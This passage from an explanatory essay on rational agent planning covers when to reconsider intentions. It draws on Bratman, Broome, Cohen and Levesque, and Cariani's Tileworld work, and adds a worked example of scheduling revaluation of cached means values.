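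No override can always tell such cases apart, because it would have to know the result of the deliberation in advance. A more sensitive override leads to more wasted deliberation, and a less sensitive one leads to more missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own threshold, raising it after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities.

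People often keep a plan out of habit, without deciding whether to reconsider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends partly on the consequences of such habits. He limits the argument to avoid "rule-worship", the mistake of following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

### Commitments that lapse with their reasons

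Deliberation takes time and effort, which is a reason to avoid reconsidering a plan, but not a reason to keep a means after learning that it has become useless. Relatedly, Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons* that intending an end requires a person to intend the means they believe necessary, but gives them no reason to take those means if the end is not worth pursuing.

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) build conditions for giving up a goal into their definition of intention. The agent pursues a goal until the goal is achieved, known to be impossible or no longer relevant. Only the last condition helps in the corridor. Under changes A and B, the agent can still fetch the key and has not yet done so, but it no longer has a good reason to. To notice this, it has to keep a record of why it wanted the key.

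An override can itself depend on a stale value. Cariani describes an early Tileworld version that reopened a plan when another goal offered enough extra points. If the corridor agent made this comparison with cached values under change A, it would compare 2 for leaving with 8.1 for fetching the key and would not reconsider. Recomputing both values would solve this, but an override is useful only if it takes less computation than full deliberation.

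Cariani therefore proposes comparing options on single features that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Under change A, an agent that could see the treasure might compare the treasure's reward of 1 with the exit's reward of 2 and reconsider its plan. Under change B, both routes lead to the same treasure, so the agent would have to compare the number of steps instead.

Cariani also argues that reconsideration should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. That is right for changes the agent can perceive or hear about, but elapsed time may be the only reason to check for other changes.

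### Spending most effort where staleness does most harm

An agent that can revalue its means separately can use the formula to set a separate interval for each, based on that means' rate of change, loss and cost.

Suppose the original example involves ten means, and revaluing each takes one unit of effort. One of them accounts for 90% of the expected loss from staleness, and the other nine account equally for the rest.

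| Schedule | Interval for the most harmful means | Interval for each of the others | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interval for all | 100 steps | 100 steps | 0.20 |
| Separate intervals | 33 steps | 300 steps | 0.12 |

The most harmful means accounts for 81 times as much expected loss as each of the others, but the agent revalues it only nine times as often, because the frequency of revaluation scales with the square root of expected loss. Half of the revaluation effort goes to that means.

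L is an average per step. If a fire exit is used once in 10,000 steps and a wrong stored route causes a loss of 1,000, its L is 0.1, the same as for a means used every ten steps with a loss of 1. An agent could save computation by revaluing a rarely used means just before using it, but in a fire it may not have time.

Separate schedules work less well when means share consequences or when a neural network stores their values in the same weights, because revaluing one means can change the values of the others. The estimates of harm can also become outdated. A means that was harmless when the designers set its interval may later control something important, so even the means with the lowest estimated harm needs an occasional check.
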